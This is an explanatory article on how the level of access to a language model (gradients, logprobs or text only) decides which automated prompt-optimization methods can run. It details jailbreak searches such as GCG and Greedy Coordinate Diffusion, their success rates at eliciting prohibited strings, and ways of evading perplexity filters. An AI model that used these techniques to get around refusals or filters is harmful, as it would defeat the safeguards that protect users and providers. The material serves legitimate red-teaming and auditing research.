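# How access to a language model determines which methods can optimize its inputs

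## Input optimization and the levels of access to a model

Input optimization is the automated search for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output, without changing the model itself. Attackers use it to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaking). Safety testers run the same searches to find weak points before attackers do, auditors use them to check what training text a model has memorized, and developers use them to find prompts that improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present an open-source toolkit that puts 17 of these search procedures behind one interface. They also apply the procedures outside chatbots, using one to write passages that rose into the top ten results of a semantic search system and another to recover a prompt that made an image generator redraw a given picture.

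Searches for better inputs differ mostly in what the searcher can observe. Someone who has the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) on their own computer can calculate which changes to the input look promising, while a customer of a commercial chatbot sees only the reply. This difference in access determines which methods can run and how many attempts they take. The provider controls it by choosing what its service returns.

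### From text to a loss

A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number in that list. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. These numbers are only labels, so tokens 999 and 1000 need not be similar. The model then replaces each label with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. As *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes, the embeddings are usually stored in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the token's row. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and zeros everywhere else, by the table.

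Embeddings matter for search because one can change them by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so one can't change token 999 slightly, but one can add 0.01 to the first number in its embedding and see what happens.

After many layers of arithmetic the model has, for the next position in the text, one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the last step in one line: multiply the final vector by a learned matrix, then apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

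$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If a model's vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability, so the three logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The differences between the logprobs are the same as those between the logits, so a full set of logprobs loses only a constant shared by all the tokens. For most searches, the logprobs are therefore as useful as the logits.

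To write a reply, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logprob is the sum of their logprobs.

For example, a user asks a small open model (one whose weights anyone may download) for a remark about the days of the week, and a searcher wants the answer to be "Tuesday is blue". Before any optimization, the model might begin with "Tuesday" in one of every thousand replies, continue with "is" half the time, and then write "blue" once in five hundred. The full answer then has a probability of one in a million. If each word is one token, the three logprobs are −6.9, −0.7 and −6.2, which add up to −13.8.

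A search minimizes a number called the loss, which is lower the closer the model's behaviour is to the goal. The loss is usually the negative logprob of the target reply, also called cross-entropy. For "Tuesday is blue", it starts at 13.8, falls to 0.7 once the model gives the reply half the time, and would reach 0 if the reply were certain. The loss can show progress that is too small to notice by reading replies. If a change to the input raises the reply's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the loss drops from 13.8 to 11.5, but a person who reads a few hundred replies before and after the change will almost certainly never see "Tuesday is blue".

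The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the embeddings, with one entry for every coordinate of every embedding in the input. If the entry for a coordinate is 0.4, raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about as much. One backward pass through the model computes all the entries. This pass uses the weights, so methods of this kind need the model's parameters, as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes.

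### The objective

The trigger is the part of the input that the search may change. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's formulation it sits between a fixed prefix and a fixed suffix, either of which may be empty, and the task is to find the trigger that makes the summed loss as small as possible:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big)$$

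Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the prefix and suffix of the $i$-th input, and $y_i$ is its target. The operator $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of triggers that the searcher allows.

In the Tuesday example, $N$ is 1. The prefix is the user's question, the suffix is whatever the chat software inserts between the user's text and the model's answer, and the target is "Tuesday is blue". If $\mathcal{T}$ held every possible text, the searcher could just write "Say that Tuesday is blue". $\mathcal{T}$ therefore holds only five-token triggers that use none of the words in the target. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ such triggers. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need around ten billion years, so every practical method examines only a tiny, carefully chosen part of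 the set.

With a larger $N$, the search looks for one trigger that works on many inputs. Suppose there are two questions, each with a starting loss of 14. One trigger lowers the loss to 1 on the first question and leaves it at 14 on the second, for a total of 15. Another lowers both losses to 6, for a total of 12, so the search selects it. But at a loss of 6, the chance of getting the target reply is only about one in four hundred, so the second trigger almost always fails on both questions, whereas the first gets the target reply to the first question more than a third of the time. Because the loss guides the search but doesn't measure success, papers usually also report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the optimized input produced the behaviour, as scored by a stated judge.

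The optimizer is the procedure that proposes new triggers and decides which to keep. A simple one changes a token at random, recomputes the loss, keeps the change if the loss fell, and repeats. This is zero-order search, which uses values or comparisons of the loss but not its gradient. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known method for attacking language models, uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps and then checks them by computing the loss.

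### What the searcher can send, and what comes back

Access to a model includes both what a searcher can submit and what the model returns, but people tend to discuss only the latter. The broadest input access lets the searcher supply embeddings directly, including embeddings that match no token. Narrower access allows token numbers, and most commercial services accept only plain text. Converting token numbers to text can spoil a search. If the search settles on a trigger in which the token "sun" is followed by the token "flower", the resulting text contains "sunflower", which the tokenizer may read as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the searcher scored. Several of the optimizers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit filter out candidates that change in this way.

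A searcher may also be able to prefill the reply, which means supplying the text that begins the model's answer. If the searcher prefills "Tuesday is", the model computes a probability for "blue" at the next position, and the searcher can read it if the service returns logprobs. Without prefilling, a service normally reports logprobs at each position in the answer that the model wrote. If that answer began with "Monday", the logprobs at the second position are for words that follow "Monday", so the searcher can't use them to score "is" after "Tuesday".

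Prefilling is useful even when the model doesn't return probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes how to estimate them by sampling the next token many times from the same context and counting how often each one appears. The full reply "Tuesday is blue" would turn up about once in a million draws, but from the prefilled context "Tuesday is", the word "blue" turns up about once in five hundred. Counting is therefore impractical for the whole reply but feasible, though slow, one token at a time.

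On the output side, the fullest access gives gradients and activations (the intermediate values inside the model's layers). This usually means holding the weights, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, under which an outsider may run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. With less access, a searcher might see all the logits, or only the logprobs of the few most likely tokens. A service may return only text, and an automated filter may return a single bit, accepted or refused. Sometimes the searcher gets no output at all and has to optimize the input on a surrogate model (one they fully control) and hope for transfer, meaning that an input optimized on one model also works on another.

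Commercial services offer different levels of access, and the level any one of them offers can change. According to *DECK* (2026), a study of methods for detecting false statements by language models, OpenAI's interface returned per-token logprobs for GPT-4o and Google's did so for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Anthropic's did not for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* had earlier listed Google's Gemini beside Claude among the services without logprobs. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model before and after further training by looking at its most likely next tokens, reports that providers cut off the list of these tokens at different ranks, and that a list of five can be too short for the comparison. The same limit affects the Tuesday search, because a first token with a probability of one in a thousand may well fall outside the top five, in which case the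 service returns no logprob for it.

### Why the requirements add up

The optimizer and the loss in a search each require certain kinds of access to the model, and the search can run only if the service meets both sets of requirements. Ben-Tov and Sharif list the two sets separately and describe them as additive.

The optimizer in the simple random search needs only permission to send text. If its loss is the cross-entropy of "Tuesday is blue", however, the optimizer and loss together need logits for a prefilled reply. (Strictly, cross-entropy uses only the target token's logprob at each position, but the service must return it for a token that the searcher names, which may rank three-thousandth.) On a text-only service, this search fails at its first step even though the optimizer is gradient-free, because it can propose triggers but cannot tell which of two is better.

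The searcher can change the loss without changing the optimizer. One less demanding loss uses only the logprob of a chosen first token, such as "Tuesday". Another uses a judge model, a separate model that scores how well the generated reply meets the goal, so it requires only text from the target. The table combines these losses with the main families of optimizer, following the requirements that Ben-Tov and Sharif give. Beam search, which appears in two rows, builds a trigger token by token and keeps the several best partial triggers at each step.

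| Optimizer family | Needs by itself | With a loss on the whole prefilled reply | With a loss on the first token | With a judge model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps guided by the target's gradients | Token numbers in, gradients out | Also prefilled-reply logits | Does not combine | Does not combine |
| Search among embeddings | Embeddings in, gradients out | Also prefilled-reply logits | Does not combine | Does not combine |
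| Token swaps guided by a surrogate's gradients | Token numbers in | Also prefilled-reply logits | Also first-token logprobs | Also generated text |
| Random token swaps | Plain text in (one variant: token numbers) | Also prefilled-reply logits | Also first-token logprobs | Also generated text |
| Beam search using the target's own predictions | Token numbers in, all logits out | Also prefilled-reply logits | Also first-token logprobs | Also generated text |
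| Beam search using an auxiliary model's predictions | Plain text in | Also prefilled-reply logits | Also first-token logprobs | Also generated text |

The gradient methods do not work with a judge's score because the toolkit cannot compute a gradient from that score back to the target's input. The toolkit also computes no gradient from the first-token loss, which it only reads from the output. This is a minor limitation, since anyone who has the weights can use the loss on the whole reply instead.

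Across 15 optimizer configurations, nine losses and five kinds of model, Ben-Tov and Sharif count 113 combinations that can run. Only three of these run against a language model behind a remote service, and all three use the judge's score. The number is low partly because the software's connection to remote language models returns only text. A service that also returned first-token logprobs would meet the requirements of random search with a first-token loss. But the low number also follows from the rule of addition, since most of the losses need something that a text-only service doesn't return.

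An optimization method can run and still fail to find a good input. For the Tuesday search, a judge that gave 1 for the exact reply and 0 for everything else would return 0 almost every time, so the optimizer would search almost at random. A judge that gave part marks, for example for mentioning a weekday or a colour, would at least produce differences in score that the optimizer could follow.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

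Researchers often use colours to label levels of access, but they do not agree on which colour means which level. They disagree most about the middle case, in which a searcher can read token probabilities but has no gradients.

Papers disagree on whether access to output probabilities counts as black-box. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the black-box setting as one in which the attacker can submit any input and receives the probability of every class. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also includes services that expose logits or confidence scores, and calls services that do not the "text-only setting". Casper and colleagues instead limit black-box access to queries and outputs, and classify sampling probabilities as grey-box. *Expanding External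 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) follows them, placing log-probabilities in the grey-box level along with input embeddings. *Diff Mining* places full output logits in the grey zone but a short list of top logprobs in a "near blackbox" one. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, uses "strict" black-box to exclude both per-token logits and the target's tokenizer. *DECK*, by contrast, calls methods "white-box" if they read logprobs.

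The term "grey-box" is no better defined. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term for partial knowledge of how a system was made, such as knowing its architecture but not its parameters. This definition does not depend on what the system returns to a query.

This can mislead people who act on a result. Ben-Tov and Sharif call BEAST, one of the beam-search methods, a black-box attack, which is correct under the first usage because BEAST computes no gradients. But they also list it as requiring token numbers as input and full logits as output, which the remote language models in their toolkit do not allow. A provider that returns only text might read that a "black-box" attack succeeded and conclude that its service had failed a test, even though nobody could have run that method against it. A regulator could make the opposite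 mistake and assume that a model that passed text-only testing is also safe from an attacker who can read probabilities.

Levels of access are less ambiguous when named by what the searcher can read. With gradient access, which nearly everyone calls white-box, the searcher can compute how the loss changes with the input representation. With probability access, the searcher can read some or all token probabilities but no gradients. With text-only access, the searcher can send inputs and read the generated text. With one-bit feedback, the searcher sees only a yes or no.

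Research on image classifiers developed similar terms years earlier. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks by the information each one uses: gradients, scores such as class probabilities, a substitute model for transfer, or only the final decision. They did this because "oracle", an older label for attacks on scores, did not convey what the attacker could see. *Back in Black* (2021) keeps transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks as classes of black-box attack, and NIST still splits black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses "soft-label" and "hard-label" for the same split. It also defines the query budget, the number of calls to the target that a search may make for each input before it counts as a failure.

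Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder it became to fool an image classifier as they saw less of its output. They altered photographs very slightly so that a fixed classifier would assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. When they could see all the class probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When they could see only the top class and its score, they succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, they still succeeded on 90% of a smaller set of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million, more than two hundred times as many queries as with all the probabilities. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price they quote for one commercial image filter of the time, the three medians would cost roughly $28, $119 and $6,500.

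Those ratios should not be applied to language models, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts, and a generated reply is neither a score nor a label. A reply may be hundreds of words long, but it doesn't measure how close the model came to producing "Tuesday is blue". Decision-based attacks on images can also start from a success. The method of Brendel and colleagues starts with a picture that already produces the wanted decision, which can be any photograph of the target class, and moves it step by step towards the original while the decision holds. A search for a trigger usually starts without a success, and the ordinary remarks about the days of the week that it gets back are too alike to show which input is closer to working.

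## Gradient access: using derivatives to choose tokens

A searcher who holds a model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss, but can't apply gradient descent directly to text. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for training a model because each weight can take almost any value, but a small step from one token's embedding doesn't reach another token's.

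Suppose the trigger for "Tuesday is blue" contains the token "table", and the searcher wonders whether to replace it with "sky". With the weights at hand, the searcher can slide the embedding gradually from one token to the other and compute the loss along the way. Let $s$ be the share of the distance covered, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the loss follows this curve:

$$L(s) = 13.8 - 1.6s + 2.5s^2$$

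The loss falls to a minimum of 13.54 at $s = 0.32$, then rises to 14.7 at "sky". Gradient descent would settle at the minimum, but there is no token there, and rounding to the nearest token returns the search to "table", where it started. Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates and tokens in every direction, but small steps still round back to the token they started from, and large steps leave the region in which the gradient describes the loss.

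### Estimating every swap from one backward pass

The solution is to treat a swap as one jump and use the gradient to estimate its effect. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derived this estimate for character-level classifiers, and the derivation is the same for tokens.

Let $e_i$ be the one-hot vector at position $i$ of the trigger. The model multiplies it by the embedding table $E$ to get the embedding $x_i$, so the loss is a function of $e_i$, and one can differentiate it even though only one-hot vectors stand for real tokens. The gradient $g_i = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers entry $a$ of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

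$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_i[b] - g_i[a] = (E_b - E_a)\cdot\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two tokens' rows in the embedding table. The right-hand side is the distance moved in each coordinate, multiplied by the slope in that coordinate and added up.

Suppose the embeddings have only two coordinates, with "table" at (0.2, 0.5), "sky" at (0.6, 0.1) and "bread" at (0.1, 0.9), and the gradient at "table" is (−3, 1). Moving to "sky" changes the coordinates by 0.4 and −0.4, so the estimated change in the loss is −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. For "bread", the estimated change is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. By this estimate "sky" is the better choice, with a predicted loss of 12.2.

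One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table estimates the effect of swapping in each vocabulary token at each position. Measuring these effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for every swap.

They are also unreliable. One hundredth of the way to "sky", the linear estimate predicts that the loss will drop by 0.016, close to the 0.01575 given by the curve above. Over the full distance, it predicts a drop of 1.6, but the loss rises by 0.9. A token swap always covers the full distance, so the estimate can be wrong even about whether the loss will rise or fall.

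### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

HotFlip relied on the estimates alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to make a news classifier assign the wrong topic by changing a few characters in each article. A beam search combined several changes, recomputing the gradient after each one and scoring each sequence by the sum of its estimated effects. For more than 90% of the articles, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Swapping whole words succeeded much less often when the new word had to preserve the meaning. These swaps flipped only 2% of the film reviews that a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly.

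*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added a step that checks the linear estimate against the measured loss. For one position in the trigger, the method uses the estimate to shortlist the $k$ most promising tokens, then runs the model on each to measure the loss. (Within one position the term $g_i[a]$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking can ignore it.) The method uses one batch of training examples for the shortlist and another for the measurements, which makes it less likely to choose a swap that suits only a few examples.

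AutoPrompt searched for one trigger that would work across a whole task, in order to find out what models had learned. With the optimized trigger, RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. On factual questions, optimized prompts put the right answer first 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. The best sentiment trigger was a string of unrelated words, including "atmosphere", "dialogue" and "Clone", that a person would be unlikely to try.

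Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), differs from AutoPrompt only in that it shortlists candidate tokens for every position in the trigger and tests a mixture from all the shortlists. AutoPrompt picks one position before testing any swaps there, so if none of them is good, the whole round of forward passes is wasted.

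This seemingly minor change made a large difference on the models of 2023. Zou and colleagues tested GCG and AutoPrompt with the same number of forward evaluations. The goal was to make a model output an exact prohibited string, 16 tokens long on average. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings against Vicuna-7B, and AutoPrompt on 25. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57 and 3. When any reply that complied with a prohibited request counted as a success, the two methods were almost level on Vicuna, at 99% and 95%. The extra positions therefore mattered most when the goal was hard to reach.

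### One step of GCG

That comparison used a 20-token trigger, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 tests per step and 500 steps. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one step runs as follows.

| Stage | Swaps still in play | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the effect of every single-token swap | 640,000 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Keep the 256 best estimates at each position | 5,120 | Sorting |
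| Draw a random sample from the shortlists | 512 | None to speak of |
| Measure the loss of each sampled swap and make the best one | 1 | 512 forward evaluations |

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, then runs the model with each of those swaps to measure the actual loss. "Sky" may be on the shortlist with a predicted loss of 12.2 but have a measured loss of 14.7. Another token with a predicted loss of 13.4 might have a measured loss of 12.9, in which case GCG would choose it instead. At each step, GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps.

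The random draw also helps because a method that always tested the 512 highest estimates would mostly test tokens far from the current one, where a linear estimate is least reliable. The estimate is a slope multiplied by a distance, so it tends to predict the largest improvements for distant tokens.

At each step, the published algorithm applies the best of the 512 swaps even if that swap raises the loss, so a searcher normally keeps a record of the best trigger so far.

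Over 500 steps, the search makes 256,000 forward evaluations and 500 backward passes. Measuring all 640,000 swaps at every step would take 320 million forward evaluations. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed a 500-step run against a model of 12 billion parameters on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory. It took about 60 minutes with their own software and 149 minutes with nanoGCG, a popular implementation of the same algorithm.

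For a trigger that has to work on many inputs, GCG adds up the gradients and the losses across the inputs. Zou and colleagues limited the length of each input's gradient before adding them so that no single input would dominate the shortlist. They also got better results by starting with one input and adding the next only when the trigger worked on all the earlier ones. This partly avoids triggers that lower the loss slightly on every input without working on any of them.

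More recent measurements support checking candidates but give weaker support for using the gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimizers on four open models, including two versions of Google's Gemma, and gave every run the same amount of computation, roughly that of one original GCG run. They ranked the optimizers by the lowest loss reached. HotFlip, which never measures a candidate's loss, came last by a statistically significant margin. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, behind two of its descendants, PAL at about 3 and MAC at about 3.5, though only PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant. PAL tests only 128 candidates per step, so it can take more steps for the same computation. A version of PAL that used random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, close to GCG.

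MAC tries to make the gradient less noisy with momentum, combining each new gradient with a decaying sum of earlier ones. Other methods average the gradient over several samples. The "table" example shows why averaging can help. The slope of the curve is −1.6 at "table" and 3.4 at "sky", and their average, 0.9, is exactly how much the loss rises. The match is exact only because the curve is a parabola. Each additional gradient also requires another backward pass.

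### Searching between the tokens

Continuous relaxation methods optimize mixtures of tokens and convert them to real tokens later. Each position in the trigger holds a mixture, such as 68% "table" and 32% "sky", and the model receives the average of those tokens' embeddings, weighted by the same percentages. The percentages can change smoothly, so gradient descent can optimize them. But a mixture has no token ID, so the searcher has to feed embeddings directly into the model.

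The methods differ in how they get back to tokens:

- GBDA keeps a score for every vocabulary entry at every position. It adds random noise to the scores and applies a sharpened softmax, a technique known as Gumbel-softmax. The result is close to one-hot, as for a real token, but still varies smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust them. At the end the searcher draws complete triggers from the learned probabilities. Ben-Tov and Sharif drew 100 and kept the one with the lowest loss.
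- PEZ keeps a free-moving embedding for each position. At every step it finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies the result to the free-moving embedding. In the example, the slope at "table" would push the embedding past the useless low point at 0.32 and on beyond 0.5, where "sky" becomes the nearest token. The slope at "sky" would then push it back.
- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step on the mixture's weights and then moves them to the nearest valid mixture, in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. If a step takes the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1.1 and −0.1, the projection returns them to 1 and 0.

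(Some papers use the last name more loosely. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, describe GBDA itself as projected gradient descent.)

All of these methods can find a mixture whose loss is very low because it lies at a point that no text can reach, and converting it to tokens then loses much of what the optimization achieved. In the 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, GBDA and PEZ produced none of the 100 exact strings on either model. Both also ranked below most of the other optimizers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, although HotFlip ranked lower still. A searcher who can supply embeddings in the final attack or test, as well as during the search, doesn't need the conversion and so avoids this problem.

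### Why images are easier

Many models accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the token embeddings. If the searcher has the weights of both the encoder and the language model, the backward pass can continue through the encoder to the pixels, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust the image until the model gives the chosen reply.

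Pixel values are also discrete, usually with 256 levels for each colour, but the levels are ordered and close together. Rounding a colour value of 127.6 to 128 barely changes the picture, whereas rounding an embedding to the nearest token can undo all the search's progress. An image also contains far more that can be changed: a 20-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 300 bits, while an uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million.

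According to Zou and colleagues, automated attacks on text had lagged behind attacks on images partly because text inputs are discrete and have fewer effective dimensions. They also cite earlier work on multimodal models in which optimizing for only the first token of the wanted reply was often enough. They found this target too weak for text triggers, because a trigger can make the first word likely by changing the subject. If the target were just "Tuesday", for example, the search might produce a trigger that makes the model list the days of the week.

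### Losses on the model's internals

The weights also let a searcher define a loss on what happens inside the model. One candidate is attention. In each layer, the model computes for every token a set of weights over the tokens before it, which determine how much information it takes from each. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, noticed that as a GCG attack on Llama-2-Chat-7B progressed, the reply drew more heavily on the trigger and less on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards attention to the trigger:

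$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}W_{ij}$$

Here $T$ is the set of trigger positions, $O$ is the set of positions in the target reply, and $W_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ places on position $j$ in the last layer. The search minimizes a weighted sum of this term and the usual cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is needed because a trigger that received all the attention would leave the model with little information about the user's request.

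With GPT-4 as the judge, the extra term raised the average attack success rate across seven open models from 64.3% to 70.6%. The gain was 12 points on Gemma-7B and 10 on Llama-2-Chat-7B. On three of the other models, it was at most 4 points, or four of the 100 requests per model.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found less benefit from a similar loss on the newer Gemma-3-12B. They tested each optimized trigger on 100 requests that the search had not used, and the median trigger did slightly worse with an attention term than with the plain cross-entropy loss. This was not an exact repeat of the earlier experiment, because their term rewarded attention from the formatting tokens just before the reply.

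They also tried a loss that penalizes activations along a "refusal direction", a direction in the model's internal representations that researchers have linked to refusing. This raised the median only slightly. Choosing a better target reply helped much more. The median rose by a factor of more than 1.5 when they replaced the stock affirmative opening with the beginning of an answer from a copy of the model whose refusals had been disabled.

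On this evidence, access to internals adds little to an attack that already has gradients and full logits. It matters more for auditors, who may want to find inputs that activate a particular internal feature regardless of what the model writes. They cannot run this search through a service that returns only text or logprobs, because it does not return attention weights or activations.

### Goals and texts that the gradient cannot handle

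A searcher usually cares about the whole reply, such as whether it is correct or does what the user asked, and there is no useful gradient for that. The model writes a reply by picking discrete tokens, and a tiny change to an input embedding almost never changes which tokens it picks. The judge's score therefore stays the same, with a slope of zero, until the model picks a different token and the score jumps.

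Gradient methods therefore optimize an imperfect stand-in, usually the probability of a fixed opening. A model might start with "Tuesday is blue" but continue "is not something I would say". Wang and colleagues found that models attacked with GCG sometimes produced the target opening and then refused. GCG succeeded 74.1% of the time on average when they counted any reply whose opening contained no stock refusal phrase as a success, about 10 percentage points more than when GPT-4 judged whether the reply met the request.

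The linear estimate also treats each position in the trigger separately, so it cannot account for neighbouring tokens that merge in the text, as "sun" and "flower" can. Anyone using GCG has to filter out such candidates in a separate step.

Finally, the loss does not favor readable text, and most of the 640,000 possible swaps at each step would turn a sentence into nonsense. A filter can detect the result by its high perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logprob per token, so it is higher for text that a language model assigns lower probability. For each of four models, Turbal and colleagues set a perplexity limit so that 90% of ordinary user requests fell below it. The filter reduced GCG's success rate against Mistral-7B from 77% to zero, and no GCG attack got through on the other three models either. But this limit also rejects one in ten ordinary requests, which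 many providers would find too many.

### Replacing the gradient with a diffusion model

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion keeps GCG's cycle of shortlisting, testing and choosing tokens, but takes the shortlist from a separate language model, a discrete diffusion model. This model generates text by filling in masked positions in any order, using the words on both sides of each gap. Unlike the gradient, it can therefore suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence.

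The search starts with a prompt of 80 masked positions. At each step it picks 20 of them at random and takes the diffusion model's 32 most likely tokens for each, which gives 640 candidates. It tests about a tenth of these. A candidate may still contain masks, which the target model can't process, so the diffusion model first fills them all at once to make a temporary draft. The target model then scores the draft, and the search keeps the token from the best-scoring candidate and discards the rest of its draft. The loss combines the cross-entropy of the target opening with a penalty for high perplexity.

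Turbal and colleagues tested the method on 48 prohibited requests. Against Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 85% of them, while GCG succeeded on none. Its lowest cross-entropy averaged 0.073, compared with 0.288 for GCG, so its advantage does not depend only on how the judge scored the replies.

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the test conditions, however. Turbal and colleagues stored the target model's weights at 4-bit precision to save memory and stopped every attack after an hour. At 16-bit precision, GCG's success rate against the same model was 25%, and they suggest that the coarser weights may have made its gradient less accurate. Wang and colleagues had earlier measured 42% for GCG on Llama-3-8B, using 500 full steps, different requests and a different judge. In addition, GCG could only append a trigger to a fixed request, whereas Greedy Coordinate Diffusion wrote the whole prompt.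 After its first success, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion also went on to collect several successful prompts, from which another model picked the best.

The perplexity filter blocked none of the new method's successful attacks, due partly to the diffusion model and partly to a perplexity penalty in the loss. The prompts against Llama-3-8B had an average perplexity of 78, under the filter's limit of 378. When Turbal and colleagues removed the penalty, the average rose to 949, and the success rate under the filter fell from 85% to 17%. GCG ran without a perplexity penalty, so comparing the two methods under the filter does not isolate the effect of the diffusion model's suggestions.

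The search still depended on measuring the loss. When Turbal and colleagues chose among the diffusion model's suggestions at random instead of by loss, the share of runs in which the target model produced the exact opening fell from 100% to zero. So although the method works without gradients, it requires access to the logprobs of a target reply that the searcher chooses.

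## Zero-order search: when the loss can be read but not differentiated

A searcher who can read the loss but can't differentiate it can still learn something about its slope by changing the input slightly and comparing the losses. For continuous inputs, a well-developed theory describes how much slower this makes the search. The theory suggests a large slowdown for a trigger with tens of thousands of embedding coordinates, but it applies only loosely to token swaps, and experiments on real models have given more mixed results.

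### Estimating a gradient from two loss values

Write the trigger's embeddings one after another as a single list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, and let $F$ be the loss. The searcher draws a random direction $z$, moves a tiny distance $u$ along it, and computes

$$g = \frac{F(\theta + uz) - F(\theta)}{u}\, z$$

The fraction is roughly the slope of the loss in the direction $z$. Multiplying it by $z$ gives $g$, a list of $d$ numbers that estimates the gradient. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that the average of $g$ over random directions approaches the true gradient as $u$ shrinks, provided that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ is the identity matrix. This holds, for instance, if each coordinate of $z$ is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability.

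In the two-coordinate example, the gradient at "table" was (−3, 1). In the direction (1, 1) the slope is −2, so the estimate is (−2, −2). In the direction (1, −1) the slope is −4, so the estimate is (−4, 4). The two opposite directions give the same two estimates, so the average over all four directions is (−3, 1), which equals the gradient. But neither estimate is close to the gradient, and the first has the wrong sign in its second coordinate. The estimates are also too long on average. Their squared lengths are 8 and 32, which average 20, twice the gradient's 10. With $d$ coordinates, the average squared length is $d$ times the gradient's.

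The extra length is noise, and the searcher has to take smaller steps so that the noise averages out. Duchi and colleagues prove that the expected error after $k$ steps is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a method that uses full gradients. Reaching the same error can therefore take $d$ times as many steps. They also prove that no method limited to such pairs of noisy loss values can do better in the worst case, apart from constant or logarithmic factors. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) similarly conclude in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that random gradient-free methods usually need at most $d$ times as many iterations as standard gradient methods.

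Automatic differentiation, by contrast, computes a full gradient with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function, as *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) points out. For a 20-token trigger with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, one backward pass returns 81,920 derivatives, while one loss difference measures the slope in a single direction. In the worst case, a search that takes 500 steps with gradients would take about 41 million without them.

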